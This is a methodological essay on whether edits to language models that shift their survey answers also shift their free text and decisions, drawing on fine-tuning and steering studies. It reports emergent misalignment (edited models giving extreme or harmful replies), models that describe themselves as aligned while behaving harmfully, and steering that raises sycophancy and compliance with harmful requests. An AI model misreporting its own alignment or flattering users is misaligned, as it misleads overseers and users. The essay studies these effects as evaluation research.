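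Shuffling the options corrects for a preference for particular letters. For rating scales, the developer can present each scale forwards and backwards and average the results, which doubles the number of prompts. A fully random order would break up the scale and might confuse the model. Averaging cancels a letter preference even if the edit has strengthened it, but a stronger letter preference also makes the answers depend less on content, so the averaged answers move towards an even spread. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) found a similar effect with base models, which scored near the centre on political orientation tests although three other methods showed a slight lean to the left. Incoherent answers may have caused the difference.

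Refusals need to be counted separately, because an edit can change which replies are left in the sample. Suppose that out of 100 replies on gun law, the original model gives 60 for stricter laws, 20 for looser ones and 20 refusals. The agreeable model gives 45, 5 and 50. Among the replies that take a side, support for stricter laws has risen from 75 to 90 per cent, even though the number of replies supporting them has fallen from 60 to 45.

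Researchers often drop replies that give no clear answer. Törnberg and Schimmel excluded 6.8 per cent of the replies in the first phase of their study because they couldn't extract an answer. Kamal and colleagues discarded an entire test whenever a fine-tuned model failed to answer some of the statements, leaving 2,693 of the 2,880 planned results. Dropping replies can affect the findings. When Kaplan excluded replies that took no position, three of his marginal results stopped being significant.

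Counting the missing answers doesn't reveal what they would have been. In the gun-law example, support for stricter laws before the edit could be anywhere between 60 and 80 per cent, depending on how the model would have answered if it hadn't refused. After the edit the range is 45 to 95 per cent, so the replies can't show whether support rose or fell.

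## Whether a shift in survey answers appears in free text and behaviour

Suppose the developer has run a control edit, reversed her survey items and counted the refusals, and her agreeable model's support for stricter gun laws has still fallen by ten points. She now wants to know whether the model's explanations of a gun bill, or the letters to senators it helps write, will also change.

Supporters believe survey answers reflect a model's views, so they expect an edit that shifts the answers to shift the model's essays and decisions in the same direction. Critics expect the shift to appear only in forced-choice answers, and wouldn't be surprised if the essays stayed the same or moved the other way. Researchers who accept only a calibrated comparison expect the direction of the shift to carry over, but not its size, after subtracting the general effects of editing. Researchers can test these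 predictions by editing a model once, then measuring its survey answers, essays and decisions.

### The same edits measured four ways

Graham and colleagues did this with the GPT-4.1 models they had fine-tuned on economics and music. Besides OpinionQA, they ran three tests of their own:

- **Judged free text.** The model answered prompts on ten topics, from criminal justice to cultural taste, and GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 0 (right) to 1 (left).
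- **A/B choice.** The model picked either a left-coded or a right-coded option on 159 questions, ten times each, and a script read off the letters.
- **Open questions.** The model said what it thought about eight social groups and topics, such as immigrants and gay marriage, twenty times each. GPT-4.1 marked every reply as extreme or not.

The reported average free-text shift was −0.19 for Econ-Right and +0.17 for Econ-Left. In the A/B test, Econ-Right picked the left-coded option 23 per cent of the time and Econ-Left 84 per cent. The free-text column below averages the topic-by-topic results, which gives slightly larger figures for these two models.

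| Model | Change in partisan gap | Free-text shift | Left-coded A/B picks | Extreme replies to open questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 before fine-tuning | | | | 0% |
| Econ-Balanced | −.013 | −.05 | 60% | 0% |
| Econ-Right | −.039 | −.20 | 23% | 28% |
| Econ-Right, chatty | −.049 | −.13 | 27% | 2% |
| Econ-Left | +.025 | +.19 | 84% | 1% |
| Econ-Left, chatty | +.026 | +.16 | 83% | 0% |
| Music-Right | −.105 | −.22 | | 51% |
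| Music-Left | +.029 | +.15 | | 6% |

Survey answers and essays shifted in the same direction for all six left- or right-coded models, as supporters of the survey method would predict, but the sizes of the shifts didn't match. Music-Right's partisan gap on the survey moved 2.7 times as far as Econ-Right's, while its essays moved only slightly further. The chatty version of Econ-Right moved more than the academic version on the survey but less in its essays.

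The three scales measure different things, so their results don't show which test found the biggest effect. A free-text shift of .19 is about a fifth of the distance between what a judge would score as a right-wing answer and a left-wing one. The A/B figure counts choices, so a model that leans slightly but steadily left could pick the left-coded option every time. The limit on the partisan gap varies by question, because it depends on how far apart the parties are.

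The A/B percentages also don't measure change from the original model, because there is no figure for GPT-4.1 before fine-tuning. Econ-Balanced can serve as the reference instead. Compared with it, Econ-Right is 37 percentage points further right in the A/B test and Econ-Left is 24 points further left, so the right-leaning edit seems to have had the larger effect. In free text, the same comparison gives about .15 for Econ-Right and .24 for Econ-Left, so the left-leaning edit seems to have had the larger effect there. Part of the reason for this reversal is that Econ-Balanced already picked the left-coded option on 95 per cent of its criminal-justice answers, which left Econ-Left very little room to move further left.

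### Where the tests disagree

Graham and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning on Gemma-3 12B, an open model from Google, and this time also ran both the A/B test and the free-text test on the unedited model. The unedited model picked the left-coded option 38.6 per cent of the time, and its free-text answers averaged .582. The table also includes models fine-tuned on essays by a classical-music snob, a defence of popular taste in music, pseudoscientific advice on food safety, and workplace advice that stresses structural inequality.

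| Gemma-3 model | A/B shift | Free-text shift | 95% interval for free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Econ-Right | −.179 | −.039 | −.056 to −.021 |
| Econ-Balanced | −.065 | −.060 | −.068 to −.053 |
| Econ-Left | +.069 | +.087 | +.071 to +.103 |
| Music-Right | −.264 | −.038 | −.063 to −.014 |
| Music-Left | +.150 | +.024 | +.011 to +.038 |
| Music-Classical | −.124 | +.013 | −.006 to +.032 |
| Music-Popular | +.050 | +.079 | +.061 to +.097 |
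| Food-Pseudo | −.118 | +.010 | −.011 to +.031 |
| HR-DEI-Focus | +.074 | +.046 | +.035 to +.056 |

Seven of the nine models moved in the same direction on both tests. The other two, Music-Classical and Food-Pseudo, moved well to the right in the A/B test but hardly at all in free text. The ratio between the two shifts also varied between models. Econ-Right's A/B shift was more than four times its free-text shift, while Econ-Left's A/B shift was smaller than its free-text shift.

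In free text, the control edit, Econ-Balanced, moved Gemma further right than Econ-Right did. After subtracting the control's shift, the estimated effect of the right-leaning content on Gemma is .114 to the right in the A/B test but .021 to the left in the free-text test. The two tests therefore disagree on direction even with a control, although the free-text difference is small and each edit was trained only once.

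One possible reason for the disagreement is that the two tests use different questions. Music-Classical's free-text average of +.013 combines leftward shifts on the environment (.14) and criminal justice (.10) with rightward shifts on cultural taste (.08) and education (.07), so a different mix of topics could easily have made the average negative. The difference in questions doesn't explain the disagreement for Econ-Right, whose free-text answers moved right on all ten ideological topics, mostly by very little.

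The choice of questions can affect the result even when a model has to take a position on every question. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models 75 policy questions from Smartvote, a Swiss voting-advice service, and had them vote on Swiss referenda. The models leaned left on the policy questions, but their referendum votes were closest to those of two centrist parties. Two models voted no on 83 to 94 per cent of the referenda, whether the proposals were progressive or conservative, which looks more like an aversion to change than a political lean. The models were unedited, so the result doesn't show what an edit would do. A researcher could test how much the questions matter in Gemma's case by rewriting the 159 A/B questions as open prompts and putting them to the same models.

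Forcing the model to choose could also exaggerate a small change. If its preference between two options is almost even, a slight shift can reverse its choice while its essay still presents both sides. If this explains the A/B shifts, they should be largest on the questions where unedited Gemma was close to even. Adding a "no preference" option, as Khan and colleagues did with GPT-4o, would also test this.

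The judge, GPT-4.1, may also have missed real changes. It might give every hedged answer roughly the same score, even if the emphasis has changed. It can detect some changes, because it measured a larger shift for Econ-Left than the A/B test did, but it could be worse at detecting shifts to the right. Researchers could check this by having it score texts with a known lean, and by having people score a sample of Gemma's answers.

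Random answering can't explain why Music-Classical and Food-Pseudo moved right. Unedited Gemma picked the left-coded option less than half the time, so a model that had started to answer at random would have seemed to move left. Random answering could explain some of Econ-Left's A/B shift, but vague or incoherent writing probably doesn't explain why its essays also moved left. Such essays should score around .5, which is to the right of Gemma's starting point. A preference for one letter could still distort the A/B results unless the researchers varied the order of the options.

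A model's forced choices can also reflect a word's associations. Graham and colleagues asked their GPT-4.1 models 160 questions about physical directions, such as which way to turn at a fork. The model trained on right-leaning academic economics chose starboard over port 58 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent before fine-tuning, although this choice is not a political opinion. The edits did not change the choice between east and west, so the effect seems to depend on words connected with left and right.

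### What the averages hide

The eight open questions are not worded to elicit any particular view, and unedited GPT-4.1 gave no extreme replies. After fine-tuning, 28 per cent of Econ-Right's replies and 51 per cent of Music-Right's were extreme. They included hostile generalisations about ethnic and religious minorities, and claims about inherited group differences, sometimes in the tone of an academic article. Graham and colleagues read every reply that the judge had flagged and largely agreed with it. Because there were only eight questions, the percentages are imprecise, with 95 per cent intervals of 7 to 48 for Econ-Right and 23 to 80 for Music-Right.

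A developer could not have predicted these rates from the average shifts. Econ-Right and Music-Right have almost the same free-text average, but Music-Right gave extreme replies nearly twice as often. The chatty version of Econ-Right moved further right on OpinionQA than the academic version, yet only 2 per cent of the chatty version's replies were extreme.

Breaking the survey down by topic would not have solved the problem. On the 2020 gun questions, the partisan gap ranges from −.23 for Music-Right to +.23 for Music-Left, which clearly separates the two models. On the questions about race, the gap is −.01 for Music-Right, +.02 for Music-Left, +.01 for Econ-Right and .00 for Econ-Left. From that topic alone, the developer might have concluded that the edits had left the models' views on race unchanged. But when asked openly about Asian people, Music-Right gave an extreme reply all twenty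 times. The partisan gap may have hidden a shift that checking the individual answers would have revealed.

Free-text tests can also give conflicting results. On a set of 85 prompts that probe for extreme right-wing views, Econ-Balanced and Econ-Right both scored .28, up from .09 for unedited GPT-4.1. Many of these prompts are leading; some, for example, treat a bigoted claim as common ground. Econ-Balanced gave no extreme replies to the open questions. The balanced training may have made GPT-4.1 more likely to go along with a leading prompt without making it produce such views on its own.

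Single scores cause a similar problem in research on *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful material makes a model behave badly on unrelated prompts. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight kinds of bad behaviour in eight open models after fine-tuning on 13 datasets. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment often misbehaved in very different ways.

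### Steering and free text

All of these results come from fine-tuning. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) tested whether the effects of steering carry over from forced choice to free text. Raj steered four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters along directions for seven behaviours, and used two-option questions to choose the layer and strength of each intervention. The effects were nearly as large on new questions of the same type. The probability of the target answer changed by an average of .124 on these, compared with .125 on the questions used to choose the settings.

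Raj then had the models write free-text replies to 24 prompts for each of three behaviours, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored each reply from 0 to 4.

| Behaviour | Steered away from it | Unsteered | Steered towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Steering sycophancy carried over to free text in both directions. Steering towards refusal did not increase refusal, and steering hallucination either way made it slightly worse. Raj did not compare the judge's scores with human ratings, so the small differences may not mean much. Still, the near-perfect replication on new two-option questions did not predict the failures in free text, so a developer can't make up for a missing free-text test by adding more multiple-choice questions.

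Sycophancy is the closest of the three behaviours to agreeableness, which is somewhat encouraging for the developer. Results for personality are less encouraging. Frising and Balcells saw little change in the text when they applied their personality directions to open-ended prompts. However, they read the outputs without scoring them, and some of the prompts, such as one asking for the primary colours, leave little room for personality. Frising and Balcells also suggest that a setting such as customer support may override the steering.

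### When questionnaires and decisions come apart

A model's decisions are a harder test of a shift in its survey answers than its essays are. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) steered four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to take more or less risk, then compared the models' self-reports with their behaviour.

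The researchers measured self-report with two questionnaires, a 44-item Big Five inventory and DOSPERT, which asks how likely the respondent is to do various risky things. They measured behaviour with two gambling tasks that psychologists give to people. In one, the player turns over cards for points and can lose by turning over too many. In the other, the player earns more money with each pump of a balloon but loses it all if the balloon bursts. The researchers read every answer from the probabilities of the answer tokens.

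The researchers built steering directions in nine ways, which fall into four families: instructions to take or avoid risk in a particular task, the model's own cautious and bold choices in that task, descriptions of people who like or dislike risk, and Big Five profiles that never mention risk. They applied each direction forwards and backwards and called the difference in the result the *swing*. For comparison, they measured the swing of eight random directions in every model. They counted a direction as effective if its swing went the intended way and was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the random average.

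| Source of the steering direction | Effective on behaviour | Effective on self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 11 of 16 tests | 24 of 32 tests |
| The model's own choices | 16 of 16 tests | weak and inconsistent |
| Descriptions of risk-takers, and Big Five profiles | 0 of 40 tests | 31 of 40 tests |

When Kocielnik and colleagues steered models with descriptions of personality, the models described themselves as bolder but didn't gamble more, even under stronger steering. Steering with directions from the model's own choices produced a median swing in behaviour of 42 standard deviations but changed the questionnaire answers very little. Those directions kept only 7 per cent of their effect when applied to the other gambling task.

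Task instructions seemed to move both. But one instruction told the model to flip as many cards as possible, so the direction might simply have encouraged it to give large numbers. When the researchers removed twelve such shortcuts from the directions, including those for quantity and task wording, only 32 per cent of the effect on behaviour remained.

They also made reported and actual risk-taking move in opposite directions by adding a direction that moves behaviour to the reverse of one that moves self-report. This worked in 69 to 89 per cent of attempts, depending on the model. A developer is unlikely to do this by accident, but it shows that these models' questionnaire answers need not agree with their decisions.

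The Big Five profiles are the closest match here to the agreeableness edit, and they suggest that the developer could change her model's personality scores without changing its behaviour. The answer format is unlikely to explain this mismatch, because the researchers used probabilities to score short answers in both the questionnaires and the gambling tasks. However, the experiments cover only one disposition in fairly small models, and a single decision about cards is very different from the work of an AI agent. None of the questions was political, and fine-tuning may link self-report and behaviour more closely than steering does.

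### Harmful models that describe themselves as safe

In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) tested the link between self-report and behaviour after fine-tuning. They trained a separate version of Qwen 2.5 32B on each of six narrow sets of bad examples. They then asked each version 350 questions about stereotypes, dangerous advice and sensitive social topics, ten times each, and counted a question if at least one of the ten replies was rated above 3 for harmfulness on a 5-point scale. They also showed each version descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which one it resembled more.

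The models trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice and extreme-sports advice gave harmful replies to 87 to 93 per cent of the questions, and nearly always chose the misaligned system as the one they resembled. The models trained on insecure code, bad security advice and bad legal advice always chose the aligned system, even though they gave harmful replies to 65, 97 and 92 per cent of the questions respectively. Taking the worst of ten replies overstates how harmful all these models usually are, but it can't explain why only half of them chose the misaligned system.

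The three models that claimed to be aligned still rated themselves as more misaligned than the unedited model did. On graded self-ratings, where 1 means fully misaligned, they scored between .28 and .41, compared with .04 for the unedited model. This change did not show when the models had to choose between two descriptions, because none had moved far enough to switch sides. In Gemma's A/B answers, by contrast, forcing a choice could exaggerate a small shift.

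Earlier work, however, seems to show that quick questions can track an edit's effect on behaviour. The best evidence comes from *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026), which fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, then trained them again on correct answers or secure code. Across 15 models, harmfulness had a rank correlation of .79 with the models' self-ratings and .90 with their stated intentions.

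The correlations pool unedited, damaged and repaired models, which differ so much that almost any sensible measure would tell them apart. The repaired trivia models are a harder test. On scales from 0 to 1, and averaged over the three sizes, the results were:

| Stage | Harmfulness of replies | Self-rated misalignment | Stated harmful intentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| After wrong trivia | .71 | .62 | .92 |
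| After correct trivia | .43 | .14 | .09 |

After the repair, the models' stated intentions were almost back to normal, but their replies were still about 60 per cent as harmful as before. Most of that harm came from the two smaller models. Vaugrante and colleagues therefore show that self-report can reveal a large change, but in their data it improved much faster than behaviour.

These questions ask models to judge themselves, which opinion polls don't do. The value questionnaires that the developer might use are more relevant. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compares answers to a 40-item version of Schwartz's values questionnaire with choices in realistic scenarios, and reports only a modest correspondence in both language models and people. Having a model reason about its values may not strengthen this correspondence. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen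 (2026) used 4,941 scenarios and found that models often wrote dialogue that departed from the values they had stated, even after explicit reasoning.

### What the developer can infer

If fine-tuning moves a model's survey answers on gun law by more than its control edit does, the developer has good reason to expect its free text on gun law to move in the same direction. The GPT-4.1 results support this prediction, but the Gemma results show that it can fail, especially when the free-text shift is small. She shouldn't predict the size of the change or the number of extreme replies. She could test the predicted direction with little effort by giving the model a few dozen open prompts on the topics where the survey moved. With steering, she shouldn't predict even the direction until she has tested that trait in free text. A change in the model's answers to a personality questionnaire gives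 her even less reason to expect a change in its decisions.

If a survey with enough items and a narrow confidence interval finds no shift, it shows that the model answers those questions much as it did before, but not that there was no drift. Those answers may be a poor guide to what the model will write, as Music-Right's answers on race and the harmful Qwen models that claimed to be aligned show. The open prompts therefore have to include topics on which the survey found no shift.

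## Which changes of view the questions can and cannot reveal

The developer needs a list of topics for her survey and her open prompts, and so far her only criterion is that they be "unrelated" to agreeableness. Gun law is unrelated in that it never comes up in her training examples, but agreeable people may tend to hold certain views on guns, and a model trained on the writing of millions of people could have learned that connection.

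If a model made warmer also came to support gun control more strongly because warm people do, that would still be drift. Knowing which traits and opinions go together in people helps a researcher guess where drift will appear and explain it afterwards.

### Traits and politics in people

Personality predicts politics only weakly. In *Personality and Political Orientation* (2012), a meta-analysis of 73 studies with about 72,000 participants, Chris Sibley, Danny Osborne and John Duckitt found that conservatism correlated at −.18 with openness to experience and .10 with conscientiousness. Openness therefore accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation in people's politics.

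Agreeableness as a whole has little relation to left-right political views, but Jacob Hirsh and colleagues (2010), in *Compassionate Liberals and Polite Conservatives*, divided the trait into compassion, which went with liberal views, and politeness, which went with conservative ones. Developers who reward sympathetic replies may therefore train different political views into a model than developers who reward courteous and deferential replies, though both would call the result agreeableness.

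Moral concerns are more closely tied to politics. In surveys by Jesse Graham, Jonathan Haidt and their colleagues, liberals put more weight on care and fairness than conservatives do, and conservatives put more weight on loyalty, authority and sanctity. In *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked at utilitarianism, the doctrine that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences. They recruited 100 people and compared 30 who mostly accepted utilitarian choices in moral dilemmas with 30 who mostly rejected them. On the Political Compass Test, the first group scored 0.8 points further right on the economic axis and 1.9 points more authoritarian on the social axis. Both groups were still on the libertarian left, and with 30 people in each, chance could account for part of the difference.

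A correlation also gives the developer a rough benchmark. If an edit raises a trait by $\Delta$ standard deviations, measured against the spread among people, the human association alone predicts that an opinion with correlation $r$ will move by

$$r \times \Delta$$

standard deviations. Raising openness by two standard deviations would predict a fall in conservatism of .36. If the model's conservatism fell by 1.5 instead, it would have moved about four times as far as the human pattern suggests, and she should look for another cause, such as training examples that sound like one political camp. The benchmark is only rough, because a correlation across people doesn't show what would happen if one person's trait changed.

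### Marking items before the test

Before testing, the developer can mark each item as a *target*, a *correlate* or *unrelated*. A target is an item whose answers the edit is meant to change. A correlate is an item whose answers she didn't set out to change, but which tend to go with the edited trait in people. An item is unrelated if she has no reason to expect its answers to change.

Whether an item is marked as a target or a correlate depends on the edit. Suppose a researcher wanted a model that cares more about suffering. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire's item on emotional suffering would be a target, because a higher rating there would mean the edit had worked. The authority items would be correlates, because a model that gives more weight to suffering may give less to obedience. She might welcome that change or object to it, but she should decide which before she sees the scores,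 so that she isn't tempted to call every change she likes intended.

Scoring can also make a value appear to change when the answers about it have not. The 21-item Portrait Values Questionnaire is usually scored by subtracting a respondent's average rating from each of their ratings. Suppose an edit raises a model's ratings of the five items on benevolence and universalism (concern for people close by and for everyone) by one point each. The overall average rises by 5/21, or .24. After the subtraction, those five items are up by .76 and the other sixteen are down by .24, although the model answered all sixteen exactly as before. The model's score for tradition would fall, for example, which could be mistaken for a change of view. Researchers can avoid this mistake by checking the raw answers too.

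Marking each item as a target, a correlate or unrelated makes the results easier to interpret. If only the targets and correlates move, the model has probably carried over a pattern that exists among people. If the unrelated items move just as much, the model may have taken on a persona with unexpected politics, been damaged, or changed its answering habits. The control edit helps to tell these apart.

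### Do a model's opinions move together?

The number of survey questions needed on topics unrelated to the edit depends on whether a model's opinions shift together, which researchers haven't settled. If the opinions lie mostly along one axis, an edit that moves one of them will move the rest, and a few dozen well-chosen questions should detect the change. If opinions move separately, the survey will miss changes on any topic it doesn't cover. For example, if an edit changes the model's views on one of 40 topics and the survey covers ten, the chance that it includes the changed topic is one in four. Adding more questions on the same ten topics won't improve that chance.

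Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, looked for a common axis inside the models. They fine-tuned four open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on political answers about crime, the economy, gender, immigration, race and science. Each topic had a left-leaning and a right-leaning version. For each topic $t$, they compared the activity of individual neurons in the two versions and collected those that differed most in a set $N_t$. They then separated *general political neurons* $G$ from *topic-specific neurons* $S_t$:

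$$G = N_1 \cap N_2 \cap \dots \cap N_6, \qquad S_t = N_t \setminus G.$$

About 4.35 per cent of all neurons were general and 0.65 per cent were topic-specific, so most of the neurons that political training affected were the same for every topic. "Topic-specific" is a loose label, because it includes even neurons that appear in five of the six sets.

To test whether these neurons affect what a model writes, the researchers copied the neurons' activity from a right-leaning version of the model into the original while it answered. Copying the activity of the general neurons moved answers to the right across topics, while copying that of the topic-specific neurons mainly moved answers on their own topic.

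Zhang and colleagues then built InhibitFT, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the general neurons so that training can't change them. They measured the unwanted spread as

$$R = \sqrt{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i \neq t}\left(s'_i - s_i\right)^2},$$

where $t$ is the topic of the training data, and $s_i$ and $s'_i$ are the model's stance on another topic before and after, from −1 (left) to 1 (right). When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on right-leaning answers about crime, $R$ was .85 with ordinary fine-tuning and .43 with InhibitFT. Freezing randomly chosen neurons didn't help ($R$ was .91).

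Zhang and colleagues report that InhibitFT reduces cross-topic effects by 20 per cent on average. In three of the four models, that figure matches an absolute fall in $R$ of about .20, which is between 33 and 40 per cent of the original spread. At least 60 per cent of the spread remained when the general neurons were frozen, so those neurons can't explain all of it.

The experiment is good evidence that the effects of openly political training on one topic spread to others. It is weaker evidence about trait edits, because their training data may not push a model left or right at all. The stance scores also, like forced-choice questions, cannot record a neutral answer, because the prompt asked for "a leaning perspective" and the judge could choose only left or right.

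### The same edits, topic by topic

The OpinionQA results of Graham and colleagues seem to show opinions changing separately. The table gives the partisan gap for the models trained on left- and right-leaning economics, the difference between those gaps, and the same difference for the two music models.

| Topic | Econ-Left | Econ-Right | Difference, economics | Difference, music |
|---|---|---|---|---|
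| Guns (2020) | +.21 | −.03 | .24 | .46 |
| Economic inequality | +.14 | .00 | .14 | .21 |
| Family and relationships | +.10 | −.03 | .13 | .25 |
| Guns (2017) | +.09 | −.02 | .11 | .15 |
| Sexual harassment | +.14 | +.06 | .08 | .24 |
| Climate and environment | +.09 | +.02 | .07 | .14 |
| Leadership and gender | +.08 | +.02 | .06 | .13 |
| Views of the future | +.06 | .00 | .06 | .17 |
| Global attitudes | +.08 | +.03 | .05 | .14 |
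| Misinformation | +.01 | −.01 | .02 | .05 |
| Privacy | +.05 | +.04 | .01 | .04 |
| Trust in science | .00 | −.01 | .01 | .02 |
| Views of government | +.03 | +.03 | .00 | .04 |
| Automation | +.01 | +.01 | .00 | .03 |
| Race | .00 | +.01 | −.01 | .03 |

Economics training split the models by .24 on the 2020 gun questions and by about .01 or less on race, automation and trust in science. A developer who had sampled only the six topics with the smallest splits would have concluded that the economics data had no political effect.

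The table can't show which of the two models changed, because Graham and colleagues don't give the original model's gap for each topic. Economic inequality is also related to the economics training, so a shift there is close to what one would expect. The surprising result is that the models differ more on guns.

The same six topics rank lowest for economics and for music, which are very different kinds of training data, and this suggests that the pattern comes partly from the questions. Topics on which Democrats and Republicans answer alike will always seem stable when measured by the partisan gap. The two sets of gun questions support this, since the same economics models differ by .11 on one set and .24 on the other. A researcher could correct for this by dividing each topic's shift by the distance between the parties on that topic, which Graham and colleagues don't report.

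Their free-text tests show much more even movement across topics. On the ten topics tested, Econ-Left moved between .15 and .23 to the left, and Econ-Right between .13 and .32 to the right. On science and technology, where the survey found almost no shift, the two models ended up .39 apart, though the prompts differ from Pew's questions. Everyday preferences, such as those about holidays and food, also shifted, but answers to a control set about hobbies, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely changed.

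Something close to a single axis is therefore plausible for the economics models, but not for GPT-4.1 trained to sound like a classical-music snob. That model's free-text answers shifted only .03 to the right on average, but this combined a .19 shift to the right on personal relationships, a .10 shift to the left on non-Western politics, and smaller shifts on the other topics. A short set of questions could have shown a shift in either direction, depending on its topics.

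A model's opinions probably shift together when the training data suggest a recognisable political type, and in unrelated ways otherwise. An agreeable persona has no obvious party, so the developer should plan for unrelated shifts and use a survey that covers many topics.

### When the edit changes a moral value

A value edit is more closely related to politics. Yuan and colleagues tested this relationship with prompts instead of edits. They showed 12 models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-5.2, a set of answers to moral questions that consistently endorsed or rejected one value, and told each model that the answers were its own. The model then took the Political Compass Test. The table gives the average difference in score between endorsing and rejecting each value, where positive numbers mean further right or more authoritarian.

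| Value | Economic axis | Social axis |
|---|---|---|
| Care | −5.8 | −3.7 |
| Fairness | −6.5 | −3.9 |
| Loyalty | +1.8 | +5.4 |
| Authority | +2.9 | +6.8 |
| Purity | +0.6 | +4.8 |
| Utilitarianism | +2.4 | +2.0 |
| Deontology (duty-based ethics) | −1.5 | −0.7 |

The directions for the five moral foundations match the pattern among people. The sizes are harder to interpret, because each figure comes from comparing a model that accepts everything about a value with one that rejects everything about it. An edit that makes a fairly caring model somewhat more caring moves it only part of the way between those two extremes.

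A model that has just seen a run of "agree" answers may also keep giving them, and on the social axis "agree" is more often the authoritarian answer. This habit might inflate the results for loyalty, authority and purity, but it can't explain why care and fairness moved the other way. Yuan and colleagues also tried replacing the list of answers with a plain description of someone who strongly endorses or rejects the value. The shifts for the five foundations kept their direction, and authority moved the social score by 9.1 points.

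The role assigned in the prompt also affected the results. Authority moved the social score by 9.3 points when the model played a strategist trying to attract a voter with the given values, compared with 6.8 when the prompt presented the values as the model's own. These models can reproduce the politics people associate with a moral outlook, and they exaggerate the association when the task rewards it. These results don't show whether a model's own answers would follow that association after an edit.

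An experiment by Yu and colleagues tests this. They steered 14 models along a direction from authority to care, then gave them the 21-item values questionnaire and one question about ideology, answered from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative). Steering towards care should raise universalism, benevolence and the combined score for the two. It should lower tradition, conformity and the wider group of conservation values that includes them.

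The values moved in the predicted direction in 64 of 84 cases, or 76 per cent. The evidence is weaker than this figure suggests, because the cases overlap and some count as successes with a slope of almost zero. Yu and colleagues also subtracted each model's average rating, so a rise in benevolence and universalism would by itself lower the scores for tradition and conformity. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the falls were too large for this to be the main cause, but counting directions alone can't distinguish such falls from those produced by the subtraction.

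On the ideology question, only 4 of the 14 models became more liberal. Four hardly moved, and six became slightly more conservative. Yu and colleagues suggest that a single question is a noisy measure and that safety training discourages models from describing their politics. Safety training could explain the four that hardly moved, all of which were instruction-tuned, but four of the six that moved the wrong way were base models. The shifts were also small, with the largest about a quarter of a point on the seven-point scale across the full steering range.

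The main text describes the ideology shifts as theoretically aligned, which is too strong for 4 models out of 14. The experiment shows that a value edit can change a model's answers about values while leaving its description of its own politics almost unchanged. The models answered no policy questions, so the experiment doesn't show whether their opinions on policy changed. A developer who wants to know that should ask about policies rather than rely on the model to place itself on a scale.

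### What a left–right battery leaves out

Some changes of view do not fit clearly on a left-right scale. Graham and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 100 questions about food safety, with accurate answers written in the style of a wellness magazine. They then used a judge to score its replies on other subjects from 0 (scientifically rigorous) to 1 (credulous). The score rose by .49 on health, .49 on religion and spirituality, and .35 on history. It rose by .27 on questions about hobbies, which suggests that the judge was partly reacting to the style.

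A more direct test used prompts in which users described dangerous delusions. On a scale from 0 (the model goes along with the delusion) to 1 (it pushes back), the original model scored .74 and the fine-tuned, wellness-style model scored .58. When a user said that a 5G tower was causing "intrusive thoughts", the original corrected the mistake, while the fine-tuned model sympathised with the user's distress and wish to act. The fine-tuned model's score on the GSM8K mathematics problems barely differed from the original's.

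A left–right test might not have detected any of this. When Graham and colleagues trained Gemma-3 on the same food-safety data, its average left–right score in free text moved by only .008. They didn't report credulity scores for Gemma, so this result doesn't compare the two tests on the same model, but it shows that such training can leave the left–right score almost unchanged.

The developer of the agreeable model has good reason to take the delusion test seriously, because her edit could obviously make the model sympathize with users who need correction. The same problem can also appear when the subject of the training data gives no reason to expect it. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on 62 business and finance questions with right-leaning answers scored .51 for pushback, lower than the wellness-style model, though the academic economics version scored .82.

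Changes in opinion about other countries are also easy to miss. The partisan gap compares a model with American Democrats and Republicans, which makes little sense for a land reform in India or a pension dispute in France. Yet the economics edits did shift free text about non-Western politics, with Econ-Right moving .23 to the right and Econ-Left .20 to the left. On Gemma, Econ-Left moved .14 to the left on non-Western politics but only .01 on Chinese politics, so one foreign topic can't represent the rest. Even these free-text scores would miss a change in sympathy for one country over another, because they place every answer on a left–right scale.

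Behaviour needs its own tests. Siu and colleagues measured the side effects of their steering against refusal, hallucination and bias with

$$E = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{d \in P}\left(y'_d - y_d\right)^2},$$

where $P$ is the set of datasets outside the target and $y_d$ and $y'_d$ are the scores before and after. Because the formula squares each change, a rise on one test can't cancel a fall on another, as it can in an average of left and right shifts. The drawback is that random variation also adds to the total, so the developer has to compare it with the value from a null test.

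In steering experiments by Siu and colleagues, reasoning barely changed, while social behaviours, such as flattering users or prolonging conversations, deteriorated by up to 76 per cent. Steering models to refuse less lowered their accuracy on everyday moral judgements by up to 26 per cent; the effect was severe in Llama 3.1 8B and negligible in Qwen 2.5 7B. In one setting, steering Llama to stop contradicting the text it was given also made it more likely to answer harmful requests and more openly biased. The experiments measured moral judgement only as a side effect and never steered it, so they don't show how deliberately changing a model's moral judgement would affect refusal or bias.

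### A battery for the agreeableness edit

With these results in mind, the developer could put together a battery like this.

| Part of the battery | Possible source | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in people, kindness, personal relationships | OpinionQA, benevolence portraits | Target |
| Giving in to users' politics or false health beliefs | paired askers, delusion prompts | Correlate |
| Inequality, criminal punishment, respect for authority | OpinionQA, Moral Foundations Questionnaire | Correlate |
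| Gun law, privacy, automation, climate | OpinionQA | Unrelated |
| Issues outside the United States | GlobalOpinionQA | Unrelated |
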